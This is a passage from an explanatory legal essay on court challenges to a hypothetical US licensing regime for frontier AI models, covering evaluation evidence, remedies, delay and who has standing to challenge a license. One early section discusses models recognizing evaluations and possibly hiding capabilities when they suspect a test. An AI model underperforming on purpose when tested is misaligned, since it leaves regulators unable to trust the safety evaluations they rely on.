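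$$P(r > 0.10) \approx 0.94.$$

That easily satisfies a preponderance standard, even if the agency has the burden of proof. For the plain setup, the same calculation gives about 0.10. The choice of setup therefore matters far more than the error bars, and the applicant should focus its argument there. If the 50 attempts were ten tries at each of five similar tasks, the error bars would be wider and the first objection stronger.

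Another problem is that models can recognize tests, which could bias their scores in either direction. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Newer models are probably better at it. The applicant would argue that its model cooperated only because it recognized the test as harmless, and would have refused a real criminal. The agency could reply that a model that suspects a test may hide what it can do.

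Suppose the model's written reasoning mentioned a test in 20 of the 50 attempts with tools. The table compares two ways the agency could answer each objection.

| Objection | Answer that would probably fail | Answer that would probably survive |
|---|---|---|
| Too few attempts | "The score was 16%, which exceeds the limit." | "Eight successes in 50 make a true rate above 10% very likely, and the applicant offered no further results." |
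| Unrealistic tools | "We used our standard tools." | "These tools are free online, and criminals used them in the cases we cite." |
| Model recognized the test | "We took this possibility into account." | "The model succeeded in 3 of the 20 attempts in which it mentioned a test, and in 5 of the other 30." |

The last answer is useful because the two success rates, 15% and 17%, are close. But a model can recognize a test without writing that down, so the similar rates do not prove that recognition made no difference, and the agency should say so. Government lawyers may want to leave weaknesses out of a denial letter, but the NRC and the FCC both did well in court after disclosing theirs.

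If experts disagree about the tools, the agency may generally rely on its own experts, as long as they are qualified and their opinions are reasonable. The Supreme Court established this in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989). A court would defer much less on simple facts. If the logs show four successes and the agency counted eight, the applicant should win without having to challenge the agency's scientific judgment.

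### What the applicant gets if it wins

An applicant who wins in court will usually get a new decision from the agency, not a license. In *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023), the FDIC had removed a Michigan bank executive, Harry Calcutt, from his job and fined him $125,000. An appeals court found two legal errors in the FDIC's decision but upheld it anyway because, on its own reading of the record, the evidence was sufficient. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed because a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. The appeals court had to send the case back to the FDIC.

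The same rule stops a court from finding the model safe and granting the license itself. Notice & Comment's *Chenery in the Trenches* quotes an exception for cases where there is "not the slightest uncertainty" about what the agency would do on remand. Under a fixed test (D), if no one disputes that the model's scores pass, a court could probably order the agency to issue the license. It could almost never do so under the other three wordings, because the agency would still have to make a judgment.

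If a court vacates a denial, the application is pending again, but releasing the model is still illegal. Courts sometimes remand without vacatur, which leaves a flawed decision in force while the agency corrects it. Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, thinks *Seven County* may implicitly endorse this practice. Remand without vacatur matters a lot to a company whose existing license the agency has revoked, because the revocation stays in force, but not much to a first-time applicant, who can't release the model either way.

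A stay has the same limitation. In deciding whether to grant one, courts consider the applicant's chance of winning, the irreparable harm it would otherwise suffer, the harm to others and the public interest. The stay in *Ohio* helped the challengers because it freed them from new obligations. Suspending a license denial would not give the applicant permission to release its model, so it would need an order allowing release while the case is pending. Few judges would sign such an order for a model that the government considers dangerous, particularly if the developer planned to publish its weights.

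The applicant can also lose despite proving an error. Section 706 requires courts to take account of "prejudicial error", and the challenger normally has to show that the mistake mattered. A court would probably ignore an error such as misreporting the 16% score as 18%. But if the agency tested the wrong version of the model, the court should send the case back to the agency, because nobody knows how the right version would have scored.

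### Whether a win comes too late

A petition in the D.C. Circuit typically takes about a year, and China Telecom's took about 13 months. The court can move faster when it agrees to expedite a case. TikTok waited seven months for its ruling in 2024, and Anthropic waited six and a half in 2026. In *Seven County*, nearly three and a half years passed between the board's approval of the railroad and the Supreme Court's decision.

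If the court takes 12 months and the agency takes six more on remand, the applicant will have waited 18 months for a second decision, which may be another denial. If METR's trend continues, newer models would by then be far more capable than the applicant's model, which would have little commercial value except perhaps as a cheaper product.

A late win can still help the developer's next application. If the court holds that the agency must justify its choice of tools, the agency will have to do so for the next model too. A developer with only one product and limited funds may not survive long enough to benefit, so a late win helps large companies most.

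If the developer has abandoned the old model, the government might also argue that the case is moot. Courts make an exception for disputes that end too soon to be fully litigated and are likely to recur between the same parties. In *Del Monte Fresh Produce v. United States* (2009), the D.C. Circuit treated disputes lasting less than two years as short enough. A developer that releases a new model every few months could probably use the exception to challenge the agency's testing method, but not to reargue one model's score.

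### Limits that Congress may put on review

Congress can restrict review by setting a 30-day filing deadline, choosing a single court, confining the judges to the agency's record and postponing a lawsuit until the agency has finished. In *Thunder Basin Coal v. Reich* (1994), the Supreme Court required a mining company to take its objections through an agency process first, because the company could later get meaningful review in a court of appeals.

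Congress could probably even exempt first-time denials from APA review, as it did for export controls. A statute's wording might also do this by accident. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a statute let the CIA's director dismiss an employee whenever he "shall deem" it advisable, and the Supreme Court held that this left courts no standard for reviewing his decision under the APA. A bill that let the Secretary of Commerce refuse any license he or she "deems" contrary to the public interest would risk the same result. Drafters should instead require the agency to "find" that the criterion is not met.

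The employee in *Webster* could still bring constitutional claims, as the wind farm company could in *Ralls*. A statute that expressly barred such claims would raise a serious constitutional question.

Punishing a developer for violating an order it never had a fair chance to challenge would also be legally doubtful. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court allowed the government to prosecute sellers for breaking wartime price limits without letting them contest the limits at trial, but the sellers could have challenged the limits earlier in a special court. *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) held that a defendant in an enforcement case can normally dispute an agency's reading of a statute unless Congress provides otherwise. The July FRONTIER Act bars such challenges to final orders. That bar is probably valid against a developer that could have sued in time, but much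 less secure against one that could not.

The hardest limit to predict is an instruction that courts accept the agency's reading of the licensing statute whenever it is reasonable, which would restore *Chevron* for AI. Bendisz notes that *Loper Bright* relied on the APA, not the Constitution, and Congress can make exceptions to the APA. But Justice Thomas argued in his concurrence that *Chevron* deference violates the separation of powers. If an agency won only because of such a clause, the developer would probably take Thomas's argument to the Supreme Court.

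## Challenges by competitors and the public to a granted license

If the agency grants the license, a rival developer may want to sue because it thinks the agency misread the criterion, or a nonprofit group because it thinks the model is dangerous. Both face obstacles that a refused applicant mostly does not. Some licensing statutes let only those who took part before the agency go to court. The Constitution requires standing, so an outsider must show a concrete injury that the license causes and a court can remedy. The outsider's interest must also fall within the "zone of interests" that the statute protects or regulates. By the time the court rules, it may be too late for any remedy to help.

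### A rival's lost customers

In 1936, a newspaper in Dubuque, Iowa, applied to build a radio station. Sanders Brothers, which ran a station at a loss just across the Mississippi River, objected that the town had too little advertising to support another station. More than half of the advertisers the newspaper was counting on had already used the Sanders station. The FCC granted the application anyway.

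Justice Owen Roberts (1940), in *Federal Communications Commission v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station*, held that a rival's losses are not in themselves a reason to refuse a license, because Congress wanted to protect the public, not existing stations. He rejected the FCC's argument that Sanders Brothers therefore had no right to appeal. The statute let any person "aggrieved or whose interests are adversely affected" appeal, and Congress may have thought that only a financially injured rival would care enough to bring the FCC's legal errors to court. Sanders Brothers could appeal because of its lost advertising, but it could win only by showing some other legal error, and it lost because it showed none.

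A rival AI developer could use the same approach, suing over the customers it would lose to the licensed model and arguing that the agency ignored the higher cyberattack score. But the competition must be real when the rival sues. In *New World Radio v. FCC* (Henderson, 2002), the D.C. Circuit held that a Washington station could not challenge the license renewal of a station in Pocomoke City, Maryland, because the two would compete only if the FCC later approved a move. If a statute required separate licenses for training and release, a rival might have to wait until the agency granted the release license.

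The zone-of-interests test is harder for a rival to meet under a safety statute. In *Hazardous Waste Treatment Council v. EPA* (1988), the D.C. Circuit held that waste-treatment companies could not sue for stricter rules on other businesses, because their interest was in selling more of their services. The same court could hold that a statute meant to prevent catastrophes does not protect a developer's market share.

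### Who is "adversely affected"

The Supreme Court's *FDA v. R. J. Reynolds Vapor Co.* (2025) concerned a denial, but it helps predict who could challenge a grant. After the FDA refused to authorize Vuse Alto e-cigarettes, the manufacturer sued together with a Texas retailer and a Mississippi trade association of convenience stores. The tobacco statute lets "any person adversely affected" by a denial sue. The FDA argued that only the applicant qualified.

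Justice Barrett, writing for seven justices, read the phrase as broadly as courts read similar words in the APA, where a plaintiff's interest need only "arguably" fall within the zone of interests the statute protects or regulates. The retailers could sue because they would lose sales, or risk prison if they sold the product anyway. Justice Jackson dissented because the application process gives retailers no role.

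By the same reasoning, a cloud company that planned to offer the applicant's model could probably challenge a denial. A rival challenging a grant could point out that Barrett cited *Sanders Brothers* as an example of how broad the phrase is. But the tobacco retailers faced penalties under the statute itself, while the rival would face only competition. The rival's case would be stronger if Congress listed fair competition among the statute's purposes.

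Congress can avoid the argument by choosing narrower words. The same tobacco statute lets only the "holder" of an application challenge the withdrawal of an approval. Broad words also affect where people sue, since joining with the retailers let the manufacturer sue in the Fifth Circuit, which it could not have done alone.

### When one license rules out another

In March 1944, the Fetzer Broadcasting Company applied for a radio frequency in Grand Rapids, Michigan. Two months later, Ashbacker Radio asked to move its station in nearby Muskegon to the same frequency. The FCC said the two stations could not operate together without "intolerable interference". It granted Fetzer's application without a hearing and, on the same day, scheduled a hearing on Ashbacker's.

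*Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1945) held that the FCC may not grant one of two genuine, mutually exclusive applications without a hearing on both. Justice Douglas, writing for the Court, thought a hearing after the grant would be empty, because Ashbacker would have to displace a station that already had its license. Justice Frankfurter objected in dissent that Congress had left the FCC free to choose its procedure, and that the FCC had presumably compared the two applications before acting.

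Granting one frontier AI license would not normally prevent the agency from granting another, but Congress could create scarcity, for instance by capping the total computing power that licensed developers may use for training. If the agency gave one developer most of the remaining computing power, the next in line would have a good *Ashbacker* claim if applicants had a statutory right to a hearing. The agency would then have to compare the developers, as the FCC did in the hearing reviewed in *Johnston Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* (Prettyman, 1949). Comparing two laboratories' plans for models that do not exist yet would be difficult, so a cap would slow the whole scheme.

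### Television viewers and doctors

The public's best early victory came from Jackson, Mississippi, where representatives of the local Black community asked the FCC not to renew a television station's license. According to the Michigan Law Review's *Administrative Law-Community Representatives Have Standing To Challenge FCC License Renewal*, they said the station had consistently broken the FCC's rule on presenting all sides of controversial issues. The FCC would not let them take part as parties because they had suffered neither financial loss nor electrical interference.

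In *United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966), the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC had to let some responsible representatives of the audience take part in the license renewal proceeding. Judge Warren Burger, the future Chief Justice, did not believe that the FCC could adequately protect viewers without the representatives' help. The FCC held a hearing and renewed the license again, but in 1969 the court set aside that renewal too.

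Under the tighter modern rule, a plaintiff who challenges the government's decision to loosen its regulation of somebody else must show a predictable chain of events from that decision to the plaintiff's own injury. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors and medical associations that opposed abortion challenged the FDA's decisions to relax its restrictions on mifepristone, an abortion drug that they neither prescribed nor used. The doctors argued that more patients would suffer complications and need their time. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the plaintiffs had no standing. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the doctors' argument would also let an emergency-room doctor sue over a higher speed limit.

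The associations also pointed to the money they had spent on studies and petitions, but Kavanaugh answered that an organization cannot "spend its way into standing". The possibility that nobody else could sue did not give them standing either.

The viewers in Jackson might still have standing today, since they were complaining about the television service they received. An AI safety group's position is more like the doctors'. Its spending on research and its conviction that the applicant's model is dangerous would not give it standing, and a hospital that expected to treat more people harmed by the model would probably lack standing too.

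### The Texas nuclear waste license

Even a plaintiff with an obvious injury can lose by missing a step at the agency. The Supreme Court's *NRC v. Texas* (2025) arose from Interim Storage Partners' plan to keep at least 5,000 metric tons of spent nuclear fuel in the Permian Basin oilfield in West Texas. Fasken Land and Minerals, which grazes cattle and operates oil and gas wells in the area, asked to intervene, or join the licensing proceeding as a party. The NRC refused because Fasken had not shown a "genuine dispute" on an important issue of law or fact, as the agency's rules require. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal, and Fasken did not take that case any further.

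Texas never asked to intervene but, like Fasken, sent comments on the draft environmental study. The NRC answered the comments and granted a 40-year license in September 2021. Texas and Fasken then sued in the Fifth Circuit, which held that the NRC had no authority to license private storage away from a reactor and set the license aside.

The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 without deciding whether the license was lawful. Kavanaugh, again writing for the majority, began with the Hobbs Act, which governs suits over NRC licenses and lets a "party aggrieved" sue, whereas the APA lets any "person" sue. Under the Atomic Energy Act, an outsider becomes a party only when the NRC admits it. Submitting a comment was not enough, because that was more like filing a friend-of-the-court brief. Fasken also argued that the NRC should have admitted it, but the D.C. Circuit had already ruled on that, and Fasken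 could not reopen the matter in a different court.

Texas and Fasken also argued that someone who was not a party can still challenge an agency that acts entirely outside its powers. Kavanaugh replied that this exception is extremely narrow. It applies only when the agency has violated a specific prohibition in a statute and the plaintiff had no other adequate route to a court. An ordinary dispute about how far a licensing power extends does not qualify.

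Justice Gorsuch, dissenting with Justices Thomas and Alito, thought the comments were enough because the environmental study was an essential part of the licensing decision. He also thought the license was plainly illegal, since a 1982 law allows interim storage only at reactors or federal sites. Gorsuch was troubled that an agency's own admission rules could decide who gets to challenge it in court. The majority correctly answered that a court can review a refusal to admit someone, but Fasken's experience suggests that this review may not achieve much.

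If an AI statute copied this wording, a state that only wrote to the agency with concerns about the applicant's model would lose its right to sue. To keep that right, it would have to ask to intervene, and it might struggle to show a genuine dispute about test results that the agency keeps secret. The Court left open the possibility that a comment might make someone a party in some less formal proceedings. Most AI licensing would probably be informal, so Congress should specify what an outsider has to do to become a party.

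### A one-in-a-million risk

A group may do everything right before the agency and still have only one injury to claim, its members' small added chance of dying in a catastrophe. The D.C. Circuit has been inconsistent about such claims. In one case, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged an EPA rule that allowed continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so adds to skin cancer.

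In March 2006, the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* dismissed the case for lack of standing. The judges calculated that even if NRDC's members were immortal, the group could expect to wait about 12,000 years for the first death. Some of their assumptions were wrong, and in August the D.C. Circuit (2006) replaced the opinion. It now accepted a lifetime risk of about 1 in 200,000 of nonfatal skin cancer as enough, because two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would probably develop the disease. (NRDC then lost on the merits.)

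In *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), a consumer group argued that a federal standard for tire-pressure warnings was too weak and would lead to more accidents. Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, required the group to show both that the standard substantially increased the risk of harm and that the resulting probability of harm was substantial. The group could not show this and lost in 2008. Sturkie and Logan (2011) examine how the court's analysis in this period varied with the nature of the case.

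If releasing the applicant's model added a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for each US resident, the risk over 50 years would be about 1 in 20,000 per person, ten times the risk that was enough to give NRDC standing. But the average American already has a roughly 0.9% chance of dying each year, which the model would raise to 0.9001%. Under *Public Citizen*, a court would probably say that neither the increase nor the resulting probability was substantial. A plaintiff could reply that the right comparison is with the risk of death from an AI-assisted attack, which may have been close to zero before. That would help show that the increase was substantial, but not that the resulting probability was.

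The same individual risk can also come from very different dangers. The model might cause many separate deaths, or it might have a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe that kills 1% of the population:

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

The table assumes 340 million residents and a group with 500,000 members.

| | Many separate deaths | One rare catastrophe |
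|---|---|---|
| Added yearly risk for each resident | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths per year | 340 | 340 |
| Chance that the model kills any member within a year | About 39% | About 0.01% |
| Chance that it kills any member within 50 years | Almost certain | About 0.5% |

The reasoning in the NRDC case applies to separate deaths, since some members will almost certainly be among the victims eventually, but not to a catastrophe that will probably never happen. The group would therefore have the weakest case for standing over the kind of harm that the licensing statute exists to prevent.

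The Supreme Court made even the first kind of claim harder in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), when it refused to accept a statistical likelihood that some unnamed member of a large group would be harmed. Mank (2011) considers what this means for the NRDC ruling. He had earlier argued that courts should ask whether there is a "realistic threat" of harm, a test that would suit catastrophic risk somewhat better.

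Outsiders are more likely to have standing when they can show a present cost. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), farmers challenged a decision that let others grow genetically modified alfalfa freely. They had standing because they would have to test their own crops for contamination even if they never found any. A bank could make a similar claim if the applicant's model can break into software the bank uses, because it would have to pay for new defenses. The bank would need good evidence that attackers will use the model, since the Supreme Court does not let plaintiffs create standing by spending money on a speculative threat.

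Ordinary exposure to a product can also be enough for standing. In an opinion reproduced on FindLaw, the Ninth Circuit let NRDC challenge the EPA's approval of AGS-20, a silver-based treatment for textiles. Under the EPA's own rule, a safety margin of 1,000 or less indicated a risk concern. The EPA approved the product even though the margin was exactly 1,000, so the court set aside that part of the decision.

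### What a court can still stop

If the challenger wins, the usual remedy is vacatur, which sets the license aside, though after a deemed approval there may be nothing to set aside. Vacatur works well for a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers, because the developer loses permission to offer the model and can switch it off the same day.

A court might still remand without vacatur. Under *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993), the D.C. Circuit weighs how serious the error is against the disruption that vacatur would cause. If hospitals depended on the model and the agency had only explained its decision badly, the court would probably leave the license in effect during the remand. It would probably vacate the license if the agency had tested the wrong version of the model.

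Vacatur is much less useful if the developer has published the weights. Suppose 200,000 people have downloaded them by the time the court rules, a year after release. The court can forbid the developer to distribute more copies, but it cannot delete the ones on other people's computers, many of them abroad. The developer would also argue that the case should be dismissed because no order could remove the danger. The court might still hear the case because it could stop further downloads and updates, but that would give the plaintiff little protection.

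An outsider therefore has to act before the weights are public. Section 705 of the APA allows a court to postpone an agency's action while it hears the case. Suspending a grant makes release unlawful again, so it has a practical effect that suspending a denial does not. The outsider must know about the license in time, so a statute could delay the effect of any license to publish weights until, say, 30 days after the agency announces it.

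### A check on the agency and a weapon against rivals

The Jackson case is good evidence that an agency can be too comfortable with the companies it licenses. The FCC renewed the station's license twice, and the matter reached court only because viewers persisted. An AI agency would be at similar risk because it would constantly deal with the same few developers, hire some of their former staff and depend on them for information. If outsiders could not sue, refused applicants could still challenge decisions that were too strict, but nobody would challenge those that were too lenient. Agency lawyers would notice the difference, and it would probably influence close decisions.

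Rivals are the outsiders most able to sue, because they have the money and technical knowledge that most nonprofits lack. They also have the worst motives. If a frontier model earned $300 million a month, a rival could spend a few million dollars on lawyers to delay it by two months and consider the money well spent. The rival would be more likely to attack the details of its competitor's tests than to argue for a very strict reading of the criterion, because its own next model would have to meet that reading too.

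Lawsuits alone would cause little delay, since a license remains in force unless a court suspends or vacates it. Most of the delay would come earlier, if the agency had to resolve every objection before deciding whether to grant a license. Makers of brand-name drugs, for example, used to delay cheaper generic versions by filing petitions with the FDA. Since 2007, federal law has barred the FDA from delaying a generic drug because of such a petition unless it finds delay necessary to protect public health.

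### Petitions, intervention and citizen suits

Congress has used several designs to let outsiders take part, and they suit different complaints.

| Design | Example | What the outsider must do | What it can achieve | Main weakness for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petition to deny | Radio licenses | Allege specific facts, supported by a sworn statement | A hearing if an important factual question remains | The facts may be secret |
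| Intervention | Nuclear licenses | Show an affected interest and a genuine dispute | Full rights as a party, including a right to sue | Slow, and the agency controls admission |
| Citizen suit | Clean Air Act | Give notice, usually 60 days ahead | An order against a violator, or against an agency that ignores a clear duty | Rarely reaches the agency's judgment about safety |

A petition to deny seems the best way to challenge a grant. The agency could publish a summary of each application, allow three weeks for petitions and answer them in its decision. Requiring sworn, specific facts would discourage rivals from filing vague objections to cause delay. The FCC limits what a station may pay someone to withdraw a petition, and an AI agency would need a similar rule to deter people from filing petitions in the hope of a payoff. Intervention would suit the rare case that goes to a formal hearing.

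A citizen suit is more useful after the grant, for example against a developer that removes the safeguards its license requires. Congress could let "any person" bring one, but the Supreme Court held in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) that the Constitution still requires the plaintiff to show an injury.

Congress can, however, create a right to information. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters had standing because they could not get information they believed a statute required a political group to disclose. If an AI statute entitled anyone to a public version of the agency's safety assessment, a group that requested it and did not receive it could probably sue. Winning would get the group only that document, but it might contain the specific facts the group needs for its next petition.
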